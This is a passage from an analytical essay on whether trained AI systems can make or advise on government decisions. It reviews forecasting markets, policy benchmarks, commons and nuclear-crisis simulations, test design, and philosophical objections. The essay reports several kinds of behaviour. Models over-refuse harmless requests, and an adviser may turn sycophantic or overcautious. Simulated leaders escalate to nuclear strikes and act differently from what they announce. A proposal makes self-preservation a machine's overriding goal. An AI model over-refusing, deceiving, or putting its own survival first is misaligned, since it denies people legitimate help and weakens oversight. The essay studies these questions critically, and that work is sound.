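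*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that ordinary proper scoring rules stop rewarding truthful forecasts in this situation. The known remedy is for the minister to choose partly at random. For example, she might run the programme with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability she had given to choosing the programme that ran. On average, both forecasts then count in full, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering her choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that this method gives a forecaster the same expected payoff as separate bets on every option.

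But the minister must sometimes run programme B. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding this by scoring forecasts of a proxy for each option's consequences that can be observed whichever option is chosen. As with any surrogate outcome, this works only as well as the proxy reflects the real consequences. Training on news archives avoids the problem, since a forecast can't affect a vote that has already taken place.

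### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that would rely on forecasts directly. Voters would say what they want, and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for factors such as health and inequality. Speculators would then bet on how each proposal would affect that measure. One market would estimate welfare if the proposal passes, and another if it doesn't. Bets in the market whose condition isn't met would be refunded. If the first estimate is clearly higher, the proposal would become law.

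Hanson bases his case on the record of betting markets. He cites markets that predicted American elections better than opinion polls did, and markets that predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. People who know little have a reason not to bet, because they'd lose money. His longer paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), works through 33 design issues. One attraction of the scheme is that voters choose the objective, while bettors, who could be AI forecasters, predict how to achieve it.

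But in the stimulus example, the two markets would settle at 7.2 and 5.8 per cent, and futarchy would reject a law that always reduces unemployment. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has repeated it since. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the flaw remains even if the market alone makes the decision. In its example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The coin whose contract trades higher gets flipped. Its contract pays $1 for heads, and holders of the other contract get their money back. A is the better coin, but a trader should pay more for B, because if someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price falls, A gets flipped instead, and the trader gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran a real market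 on these rules, people bid the price of B far above that of A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices mislead, but only when new information arrives after the prices form and before the decision. He advises announcing when the decision will happen, reading the prices just before it, and letting people with inside information trade. If everybody betting on the stimulus already knows whether there's a recession, the markets show 8 and 9 per cent and the law passes. Dynomight acknowledges that the prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed, but adds that slightly different rules could keep them wrong to the end.

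I think Hanson is right about the logic but too optimistic about governments. A finance ministry sees tax receipts before anyone else, so traders would still treat its support for a stimulus as a bad sign. Letting officials bet on what they know would correct the prices, but it would also let them profit from confidential government information.

Hanson's other reply, in the post *Decision Selection Bias* on his blog Overcoming Bias, is to reject at random about 5 per cent of the changes that would otherwise go through. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on this lottery, and the stimulus example suggests that they would. If the lottery cancels one approved stimulus in twenty, average unemployment in all the years without a stimulus rises only from 5.8 to about 5.9 per cent, still below the 7.2 per cent average in years with one. The stimulus still looks harmful because parliament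 approves it mostly in recessions. In the years when parliament approves a stimulus, unemployment averages 8.2 per cent (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5) if the lottery cancels it and 7.2 per cent if it goes ahead. The difference of one point is the stimulus's true effect.

Bets on what happens if a law is cancelled would be refunded 95 per cent of the time, so traders would have little reason to research them carefully. An AI forecaster doesn't need to tie up money, but it needs resolved cases to learn from. A government that assigned places on job programmes by lottery would have thousands of cases within a year. If it approved a stimulus every five years and cancelled one in twenty, it would wait about a century for the first cancellation.

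## Testing whether a trained system decides well

A system with a good forecasting record can still give bad advice, because decisions such as setting a tax or closing a school also require judging which effects matter most. Someone has to test the system's decisions before a government relies on it, but most existing tests measure something easier than decision quality.

### Benchmarks built from policy documents

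A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, so that researchers can compare systems. In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,000 passages of recent Chinese and English policy documents. A language model wrote questions about the passages, which asked what a clause means, how to solve a problem under the policy, or whether something complies with it. Each answer got one mark for how closely its text matched a reference answer and another for whether a language model judged it to be right.

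The similarity and accuracy scores often conflicted. A small Llama model had the lowest accuracy of the 11 models, 40 per cent, but the highest similarity score, because a model can get close to the reference by repeating clauses from the policy. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, at 77 per cent.

Even the accuracy mark measures faithfulness to the document, not the document's merits. One problem-solving question is about what technology companies must do to promote science to the public, and the reference answer restates the relevant article of the law. A model could lose the mark for adding that the article would achieve little, because the judge checks for information that the reference doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 2,500 of these questions. Its accuracy rose from about 53 to 96 per cent, well above all the larger models, but its score on a hard science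 test stayed at 37 per cent, so it had probably learned what earns marks on this benchmark.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 21,000 questions on American and Chinese policy for *PolicyLLM* and tested 11 models on them. The best model averaged 66 per cent. Models scored 42 to 62 per cent on remembering facts and 66 to 80 per cent on applying policies to practical problems. The higher scores on application look encouraging, because an adviser can look up a date but has to work out what a rule means for a particular town. However, only 256 of the questions describe a scenario and ask for a decision, while 7,849 are about articles and dates. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real policy work involves more ambiguity and value judgements than multiple-choice questions can capture.

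PubRec-Bench, from *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), is the closest of these benchmarks to real advice. The researchers collected 493 recommendations from 110 reports on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children. They gave three language models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked them to write their own. People with experience of government policy-making then rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations from 1 to 3. The sample averaged about 2.9 for coherence and 2.8 for relevance to the evidence, but the raters thought an agency could act on only about 60 per cent of the recommendations.

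It's hard to say whether 60 per cent is good, because the study gives no such figure for the recommendations that people wrote. Automatic marking can't easily replace the experts, because none of the automatic scores correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and two of the three models used as markers favoured their own work.

Suppose a resident dies after a care home misses signs of illness, and a model recommends that social workers review every resident's placement once a year. The advice is coherent, relevant and easy to act on, but it may take social workers away from the residents who need them most. The three benchmarks would miss this problem because they don't measure what happens after someone follows the advice. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher, but the benchmarks would still measure the same skills.

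### Predicting what people choose

An evaluator can also test whether a system knows what people want. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used choices that 1,991 Chilean adults made between pairs of policy proposals from 2019. They told a model each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale from 1 to 10, then had it choose between the same two proposals.

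The main test used each person's last two choices, 3,982 choices in all. The models matched the person's choice between 53 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A simple measure of each proposal's popularity, which ignores who is choosing, matched 68 per cent of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers calculated popularity from the same people's first 18 choices, which the models never saw. The models' score of 61 per cent is also closer to what anyone could achieve than it looks, because adding people's personal details to the popularity measure raised its score only to 69 per cent. But a government that wants to know which proposals people prefer can run a survey, which on this evidence would be a better guide than the models.

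The models' choices also depended on how the question was presented. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 17 to 31 per cent of their choices. When one model saw only a number for each person's politics, the left-right divisions it simulated across the proposals correlated negatively with those among real Chileans (−0.44). When the researchers explained that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41. Two testers who each tried only one of these wordings could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model understood Chilean politics.

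Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may do better. Even a perfect score would only show that a system can predict preferences, and people can prefer a proposal because they are mistaken about what it would do.

### Sharing a fishery

Other tests examine how a system behaves when its choices have simulated consequences. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a game in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the players privately decide how much to catch, then see everyone's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

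The five players can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the players want 60 tons, but the lake holds only 40.

Piatti and colleagues ran the fishing game and two equivalent ones, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, five times with each model. GPT-4o did best and kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, or 53 per cent. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o players after three months, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell to 33 per cent.

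The players did better when given a hint that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, as described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Piatti and colleagues based the hint on universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the hint also includes the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may come from players not having to calculate it.

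Better reasoning may not solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which it didn't reliably lead to cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which players could pay to punish free riders, but the models built for reasoning avoided paying and free rode more often themselves.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closer to government, because its five players can write rules, fine anyone who overfishes and expel members. When fish were plentiful, all five survived 22.5 percentage points more often with these powers. The advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed everyone, which is discouraging because people need rules most when resources are scarce.

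The game is still much simpler than a real fishery. Players know how many fish there are and how fast they breed, which no fisheries ministry knows. Real crews have different debts, boats and tempers, but in many versions of the game all the players run on the same model, as in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used GPT-4.1 among other models. This makes the game an easy test, which a system fails if it empties the lake in the first month. Passing it doesn't show that the system could set quotas for the North Sea.

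### Simulated military crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having eight copies of each lead eight invented countries through 14 rounds of diplomacy and conflict. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between two nuclear powers, using newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one without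 telling the opponent it had done so.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

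GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in every game that had a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline and lost every game without one. An evaluator who tested it only without a deadline might have called it safe.

There are good reasons to doubt that the models would advise a real government in the same way. The games had winners and losers, so escalating may have been a sensible way to play. The instructions gave the leaders personality traits, such as a taste for risk, and in one scenario told the rising power that its chance might not come again. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate, as Payne accepts. Every player was a model, so the games don't show what people would have done. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated clash between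 the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

The format of a test greatly affects its results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios by experts in international relations. In the questions about a crisis, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Payne's figures were 64 to 86 per cent, but they counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. That explains only part of the difference, because a 2 per cent risk in each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over a game.

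Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

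Unlike a real adviser, a model answering in this format cannot ask for more information or attach conditions to a recommendation. The researchers let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions. In all 14 rejections on arms control, the models proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

### A procedure for a better test

None of the tests so far measures what a recommendation achieves in the real world. An evaluator could measure this for decisions that local governments make in large numbers, such as changes to bus routes.

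The test should use decisions that come after the system's training text ends, preferably ones nobody has made yet. Otherwise, as with forecasts, the test may only measure the system's memory. Edwards and colleagues concede that their models may have seen some of the reports in training, and suggest using newly released ones. The system should get the same file as the officials and no later news.

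The city's transport planners then make their own recommendations without seeing the system's. Someone puts both sets into the same format, giving the proposed route, its cost and the reasons, so that raters can't recognise the system by its style or reward it for writing more. Experts and passengers rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them. This would supply the comparison that PubRec-Bench lacks. A score of 60 per cent would be good for the system if raters thought a city could act on 50 per cent of its planners' proposals, but poor if they thought it could act on 90 per cent. Blind ratings can't catch a mistake that the raters share with the planners or the system, such as overestimating how many people will leave their cars at home.

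The evaluator should also give the system each case in several wordings, and repeat some wordings exactly. The rewording might reverse the order of the options, change the political party of the person asking, or replace "one in ten passengers lose their stop" with "nine in ten keep it". If the recommendation changes in 25 per cent of reworded cases and 22 per cent of exact repeats, the wording has little effect and the system is inconsistent anyway. If the figures are 25 and 2 per cent, officials could get the answer they want by phrasing the question carefully. A few versions should change a fact that matters, such as the cost, because a system that always recommends the same thing would pass every other consistency check. Consistency is also weak evidence of quality. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about crises and also recommended nuclear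 strikes most often.

In some test cases, the user should ask for help with a bad plan. For example, a councillor might ask the system to draft a scheme that pays residents for every bag of litter they hand in. People could fill the bags with household rubbish. A good adviser would point this out and suggest another way to reduce litter, such as paying for each street that passes an inspection. A sycophantic system would draft the scheme without comment, and an overcautious one might refuse to help. The evaluator also has to include sound plans, because a system that objected to everything would otherwise score well.

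Finally, the evaluator has to wait for the results. Before the city decides, the system and the planners each state how likely their proposal is to meet a target, such as 500 more passengers a day after a year. The evaluator can then apply a proper scoring rule to the forecasts for the proposals that go ahead. This can expose advice that impressed the raters but didn't work. Everyone has to agree on the measures in advance so that neither side can pick whichever result makes its proposal look best. The measures have to include some for people whose results an average would hide, such as passengers in wheelchairs.

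The city will still see only what happens under the proposal it adopts. If the system and the planners disagree about many routes, the city could draw lots to decide whose proposal to follow on each one, and compare the results. If a lottery would be unacceptable, the evaluator can score the system's forecast for the planners' choice. That tests whether the system understood the effects of that choice, but not whether its own proposal would have worked better.

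### Why a single decision proves little

A city that follows the system's advice on one bus route and gains passengers has learned very little about the system, because a poor adviser can be lucky. Suppose the system's proposals succeed 70 per cent of the time and the planners' proposals 60 per cent. If each side makes one decision, there's a 28 per cent chance that only the system succeeds, an 18 per cent chance that only the planners do, and a 54 per cent chance that both succeed or both fail. To detect the difference reliably, the evaluator would need about 360 decisions from each side. Several cities together could supply that many decisions about bus routes, but no country changes its pension age often enough to be tested this way.

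Rare disasters are even harder to detect. A system that gives catastrophic advice in 1 per cent of decisions has a 37 per cent chance of making its first 100 without a catastrophe. After 300 decisions without one, an evaluator could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That might be good enough for bus routes, where the city can restore the old timetable, but not for advice on going to war. A government can't collect 300 real cases of that decision, so it has to rely on rewritten scenarios, bad plans and blind comparisons with its own officials.

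## Whether training can make a system sensitive to consequences

Some philosophers and social scientists expect AI systems to fail such tests. They think a machine that learns from data and feedback can't judge how a decision would affect people, however well it scores on decisions about bus routes. In their view, it can't have consequence-sensitivity, the disposition to change a decision because of its effects on people rather than because of how someone worded the question. Their reasons differ, and some apply equally to human ministers.

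### Nothing to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, another philosopher, developed this remark into a distinction between two kinds of intelligence. Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, gives the name "reckoning" to the calculation that computers excel at. Judgment, according to his 2019 book, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* sums up what he thinks machines lack as "skin in the game". The argument goes like this:

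1. A decider judges well only if the results matter to it.
2. Nothing matters to a machine, because it has nothing to lose.
3. So a machine can calculate what a cut in disability benefit would save, but it can't judge whether to make the cut.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, at the University of Southern California, accept something like the first premise and want to make the second one false. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its overriding goal, as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that an animal learns from its feelings when its body needs repair, and that a machine that senses its own vulnerability should likewise act to reduce threats to itself.

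*Need is All You Need* (2022) tested a small version of this idea with neural networks that sorted pictures of digits or clothes. The pictures a network processed could speed up or slow down its learning, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the labels changed quickly.

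Vulnerability may therefore help a machine keep up with a changing world, but the network was protecting itself. A benefits system built on this principle would also protect itself, and it would be sensitive to the troubles of people on benefits only if those troubles threatened its survival.

Elected politicians already have stakes of this kind, which sometimes lead to bad decisions. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president with a lot to lose at the next election therefore has a reason to spend on relief rather than preparation. Courts treat a personal stake as a disqualification, so a judge who owns shares in a company has to hand its case to someone else.

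Officials also rarely live with the results of what they decide. Few ministers who cut disability benefit will ever claim it, but hardly anyone concludes from this that they can't judge whether to cut it. So the first premise is false if "matter" means personal gain or loss.

Smith defines judgment as dispassionate, so he probably means that a decider must be committed to understanding the world accurately and care what happens in it. That version of the premise is harder to dismiss.

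### Caring and responding

Someone cares about consequences if it matters to them what happens to the people affected, and responds to consequences if they would decide differently when the consequences were different. People often do both, but they can do either without the other.

In the 1970s American prison inmates began frightening teenagers with accounts of prison life, in programmes known as Scared Straight. The organisers cared about keeping the teenagers out of trouble. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed nine randomised trials and found that teenagers who took part committed more offences than those who did not, but some places kept running the programmes. By contrast, the Greek border-testing system had no feelings about travellers, yet it tested more travellers from a country when their infection rate rose.

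In that system, reward played the role that fear of infection might play in a person. But reward covers only what engineers thought to measure, and the sceptics have a good point here. Suppose a system plans bus routes to gain passengers at low cost, and the cheapest new route makes children cross a dual carriageway to reach their stop. If the reward doesn't count road deaths, the system has no reason to avoid that route. A human planner who cares about the children will probably notice the danger, even though her job description doesn't mention it.

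Unlike the route planner, a language model was trained on a lot of text about children and traffic, so it can mention the danger without being asked. An evaluator could measure how reliably it does this by giving the model and human planners 100 plans, each with one unlisted harm, and counting how many of the harms each mentions. Hindsight feedback would reinforce this behavior if the simulator showed raters the accident before they rated the plan.

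To make a good decision, the decider has to respond to its consequences. People usually respond to effects that nobody listed because they care, so a machine that doesn't care needs another way to take those effects into account. Someone who loses a benefit may still want to hear about it from someone who can feel sorry, but that preference concerns who has the right to decide, and a decision can be correct without satisfying it.

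### Records and theories

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, object to the data that machines learn from. They write about science and business, but the argument also applies to a government trying something new:

1. A trained system believes whatever its records make likely.
2. The records come from old policies, so they may count against a new policy that would work.
3. To recognise such a policy, someone needs a causal theory that goes beyond the records.
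4. Training on records can't produce a theory like that.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a human flying machine was impossible. In 1903, after a rival's machine failed in public, the New York Times estimated that success might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Felin and Holweg say anyone who had matched their beliefs to the evidence would have sided with LeConte. The Wrights believed more than the data supported, which Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry, and that belief led them to run experiments that produced new data.

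Felin and Holweg admit they chose this example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right. Governments have acted on many unlikely beliefs that were wrong. In 1958 China's leaders reasoned that killing sparrows, which eat grain, would leave more for people. But sparrows also eat insects, which then multiplied and damaged crops during a famine. China's leaders tested their theory on the national harvest, whereas the Wrights could test theirs on model wings in a wind tunnel and then on gliders.

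*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) includes replies from a panel that included Felin. Felipe Csaszar, who studies business strategy, points out that people also learn only from the past. He thinks AI systems can find new ideas by searching through huge numbers of combinations and having several models criticise one another's plans, if researchers supply a clear signal of which plans are better. Karim Lakhani of Harvard adds that the Wrights drew on 30 years of earlier research. He also wants critics to compare AI systems with real experts rather than perfect ones. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about half of the cavities.

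In his own contribution, Felin repeats a thought experiment in which a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have produced the answer that Galileo was wrong about the Earth moving around the Sun. Researchers in Zurich have since built similar models, trained only on texts from before a cutoff such as 1913. Felin says that these models summarise the beliefs of their time and that we can learn nothing useful about the future from them. But he doesn't compare them with people from 1913, most of whom would also have had nothing useful to say about the future.

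His evidence from venture capital is stronger. Bonelli found in a 2025 study that investors who adopted machine learning chose companies that resembled earlier successes. They got better at predicting ordinary outcomes and worse at finding the rare company that does spectacularly well. This would be a serious fault in a system that allocates research grants, where a few projects produce most of the benefit. It would matter less for a pension office, which mainly needs to avoid disasters.

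The claim that training can't produce causal theories is too strong. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (April 2024) argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model could learn to produce much as it learns to produce a sequence of words. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in 2023. They trained a system only to imitate an expert's experiments in a small simulated world, and it could then run its own experiments and discover causal links that were not in its training data. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) reported that AI systems and human scientists each have strengths, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can't theorise at all.

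Models can also learn from randomised trials, which show what an action caused without the confounding found in ordinary records, and from text, which contains theories about policies nobody has tried. For example, no country had records of a national market in sulphur dioxide permits on the scale of the one Congress created in 1990. But the economist John Dales had explained in a 1968 book how pollution permits could work. A model trained on text up to 1989 could have learned his theory, though it would still have had to judge whether he was right.

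A model that has read an explanation can't necessarily apply it to a new situation. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist on the same panel, reviews evidence that language models are better at recognising that one event usually precedes another than at reasoning abstractly about causes. Further training can help, but the model needs reliable answers to learn from. She thinks such answers may exist for a routine marketing campaign, but it's unclear what would count as one for a large and novel decision.

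The introductory essay to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, makes it easier to see how much of government this affects. It distinguishes four tasks, which an employment ministry might face as follows:

| Task | A ministry's version |
|---|---|
| Predict what happens if things continue | Forecast next year's unemployment |
| Estimate the effect of a familiar action | Expand an existing job programme |
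| Predict the effect of an action tried elsewhere | Copy Denmark's job programme |
| Work out a new way to reach a goal | Invent an institution that no country has |

Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest for the last row, but most of a ministry's work falls in the other three. Copying Denmark's programme is still hard, because it may depend on Danish unions or taxes, and a system would need an explanation of why it worked there.

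An evaluator can partly test whether a system is sensitive to consequences by changing a cause and seeing whether the advice changes. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) describes human reasoning as causal and open to revision. Suppose a system advises against a rent freeze because landlords would turn their flats into holiday lets. If the evaluator adds that the town has banned holiday lets, the system should drop that objection. If it repeats the objection, it has learned what people usually say about rent freezes but isn't applying the reason behind it.

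### Knowledge that nobody writes down

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because so much depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among millions of people, and many would be out of date before they reached a planner.

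The political scientist James Scott collected cases of what happens when governments ignore this kind of knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce because they counted only timber in their tables. The first crop did very well. Later crops did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters had never included in the tables.

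If a decision depends on facts that never become data, it seems right that no amount of training on data will supply them. But Hayek and Scott were writing about human officials, who work from the same data. Their argument supports letting the village decide about its forest, but it doesn't favour a minister in the capital over an AI system there.

A language model could even reduce the problem a little by asking people directly. No ministry has the staff to interview 10,000 villagers about how they use a forest, but a chatbot could do it in a week. Some knowledge would still be missing. People keep quiet about things that could hurt them, as the refugees in Jordan may have done about informal jobs. A forester may recognize a sick tree without being able to explain how. The chatbot also has to ask the right question, which is hard if nobody in the ministry knows that the undergrowth matters.

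Sometimes the person affected could have supplied the missing fact in a minute. From 2015, the Australian government looked for benefit overpayments with a system that became known as Robodebt, which in many cases assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. Robodebt would spread her income over 26 fortnights and calculate that she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight in which she claimed, and the government would send her a bill. She would know which weeks she had worked, but the government would require her to prove it. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

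### Causes that affect everyone

Dan McQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, cites Robodebt as a scandal that officials could have prevented by listening to the people affected. He is right, although the system used simple division, not machine learning. His other example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did involve a machine learning model, which selected claims for checking.

McQuillan argues more broadly that AI can't address the structural causes of social problems. It learns correlations from the world as it is, so in his view it can only repackage the status quo. It may also make matters worse. If a system labels a family "troubled", social workers will treat the family differently, and the family's reactions may then seem to confirm the label.

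This has a sound statistical basis. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it couldn't explain why one person got cancer and another didn't. Similarly, suppose a council trains a system to predict which tenants will fall behind with their rent. If rents have outgrown wages across the whole town, that won't distinguish one tenant in the data from another. The system will pick out tenants with irregular pay or a recent divorce, and the council will send them reminder letters.

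Researchers can study a structural cause if they find or create variation in it. In the 1990s the American government used a lottery to give some families in public housing vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported in 2016 that children who moved before they were 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties. A system trained on these results could learn that neighbourhoods affect children's later earnings, but it could not learn this from the files of families who all lived in the same neighbourhood.

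The question officials ask is often the tighter limit. A system that ranks tenants by risk can't answer that rents are too high, because it can only output a ranking. A chatbot asked why so many tenants are in arrears could give that answer. McQuillan would prefer people's councils and assemblies to AI. These could help by deciding what officials should ask, and officials could still use an AI system to help answer it.

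### Alarming words and harmful results

These arguments predict that trained systems will respond badly to consequences, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) found that when language models decide whether to refuse a request, they often react to alarming words more than to likely harm. They called this fault "consequence-blindness". For example, a model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program, but answer a question about robbing a bank in a video game with details that would work in a real bank.

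To measure this, the team built 150 sets of four requests on subjects such as chemistry, finance and computer security. Within each set, they varied the wording and the likely harm separately, so some harmful requests sounded innocent and some harmless ones sounded dangerous. GPT-4o drafted the requests and graded the answers, and people checked its work.

All 12 models in the main comparison made many mistakes on the requests with misleading wording. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind mostly made more of the other. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters helped with 18 per cent of the harmful requests that sounded innocent, but refused 65 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, the figures were 84 and 9 per cent.

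But "blindness" overstates the result. All 12 models answered the harmless requests that sounded dangerous more often than the harmful ones that sounded innocent, by 8 to 42 percentage points. A model that reacted only to wording would have refused all the harmless requests and answered all the harmful ones. Likely harm therefore influenced the models more than wording did, though for most of them the difference was small.

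Wu and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 example answers. One version of the examples contained only safe answers, another added reasoning about safety, and a third added reasoning about what would happen if the model complied. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Answered harmful requests that sounded innocent | Answered harmless requests that sounded dangerous | Difference |
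|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 74.0% | 13 points |
| Safe answers only | 14.8% | 31.2% | 16 points |
| With reasoning about safety | 19.5% | 45.0% | 26 points |
| With reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 46.8% | 30 points |

Training on safe answers alone made the model refuse far more requests, harmful and harmless alike, and hardly improved its ability to tell them apart. Adding reasoning about consequences more than doubled the difference between its refusal rates for the two kinds. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved by a similar amount, from 13 to 29 points. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reasoning about safety, and with 150 requests of each kind, the last few points could be due to chance.

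The training raised Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests from 26 to 53 per cent, although the rate fell slightly on a separate test of harmless requests with sensitive words. An adviser that turned down half of the harmless questions about "cutting" or "targeting" benefits would be of little use to a ministry.

Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each request's likely harm from Qwen's internal activity. The probe was trained only on requests whose wording matched their likely harm, but in the model's middle layers it was almost perfect on requests with misleading wording too. Its accuracy fell in the later layers, which are closer to the answer. The model therefore seems to contain information about consequences that it doesn't consistently use. This is encouraging, because it's probably easier to train a model to use what it has already learned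 than to teach it from nothing.

More reasoning doesn't automatically solve the problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do worse because they refuse too much. Their figures support this for Qwen3-30B, whose reasoning version refused 57 per cent of the harmless requests, against 38 per cent for the ordinary version. But the DeepSeek models refused too little, helping with most of the harmful requests.

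The study tested only small and medium-sized, freely available models, and the strongest current systems may do better. It also covers dangerous requests in a chat, where the harm is usually obvious once someone looks past the wording. The harm in a government rule can be much harder to see. Britain's Universal Credit, for example, had an accounting rule that counted wages in the monthly period in which a person received them. If a bank holiday brought payday forward by a day, some workers appeared to have been paid twice in one period and not at all in the next, so they lost benefit. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of four single mothers who had challenged the rule.

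The 2026 experiments by Törnberg and Schimmel and by Jensen and colleagues suggest that how a question is put affects policy advice too, but neither study varied how much harm a policy would do. An evaluator could write a harmful and a harmless version of the Universal Credit rule and describe each in both bland and alarming language. A consequence-sensitive adviser would object to the harmful version and accept the harmless one, however each was described. To tell them apart, it would have to work out what happens to someone whose payday falls next to a bank holiday.

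## Whether training can give a system the values that judgement needs

A system might work out correctly that the Universal Credit rule would cost some workers a month's benefit, but it would still have to judge how much that loss mattered compared with the cost of changing the rule. Some critics accept that machines may become very good at working out a rule's effects but doubt that training can equip them to judge how much those effects matter.

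### Prediction and judgement

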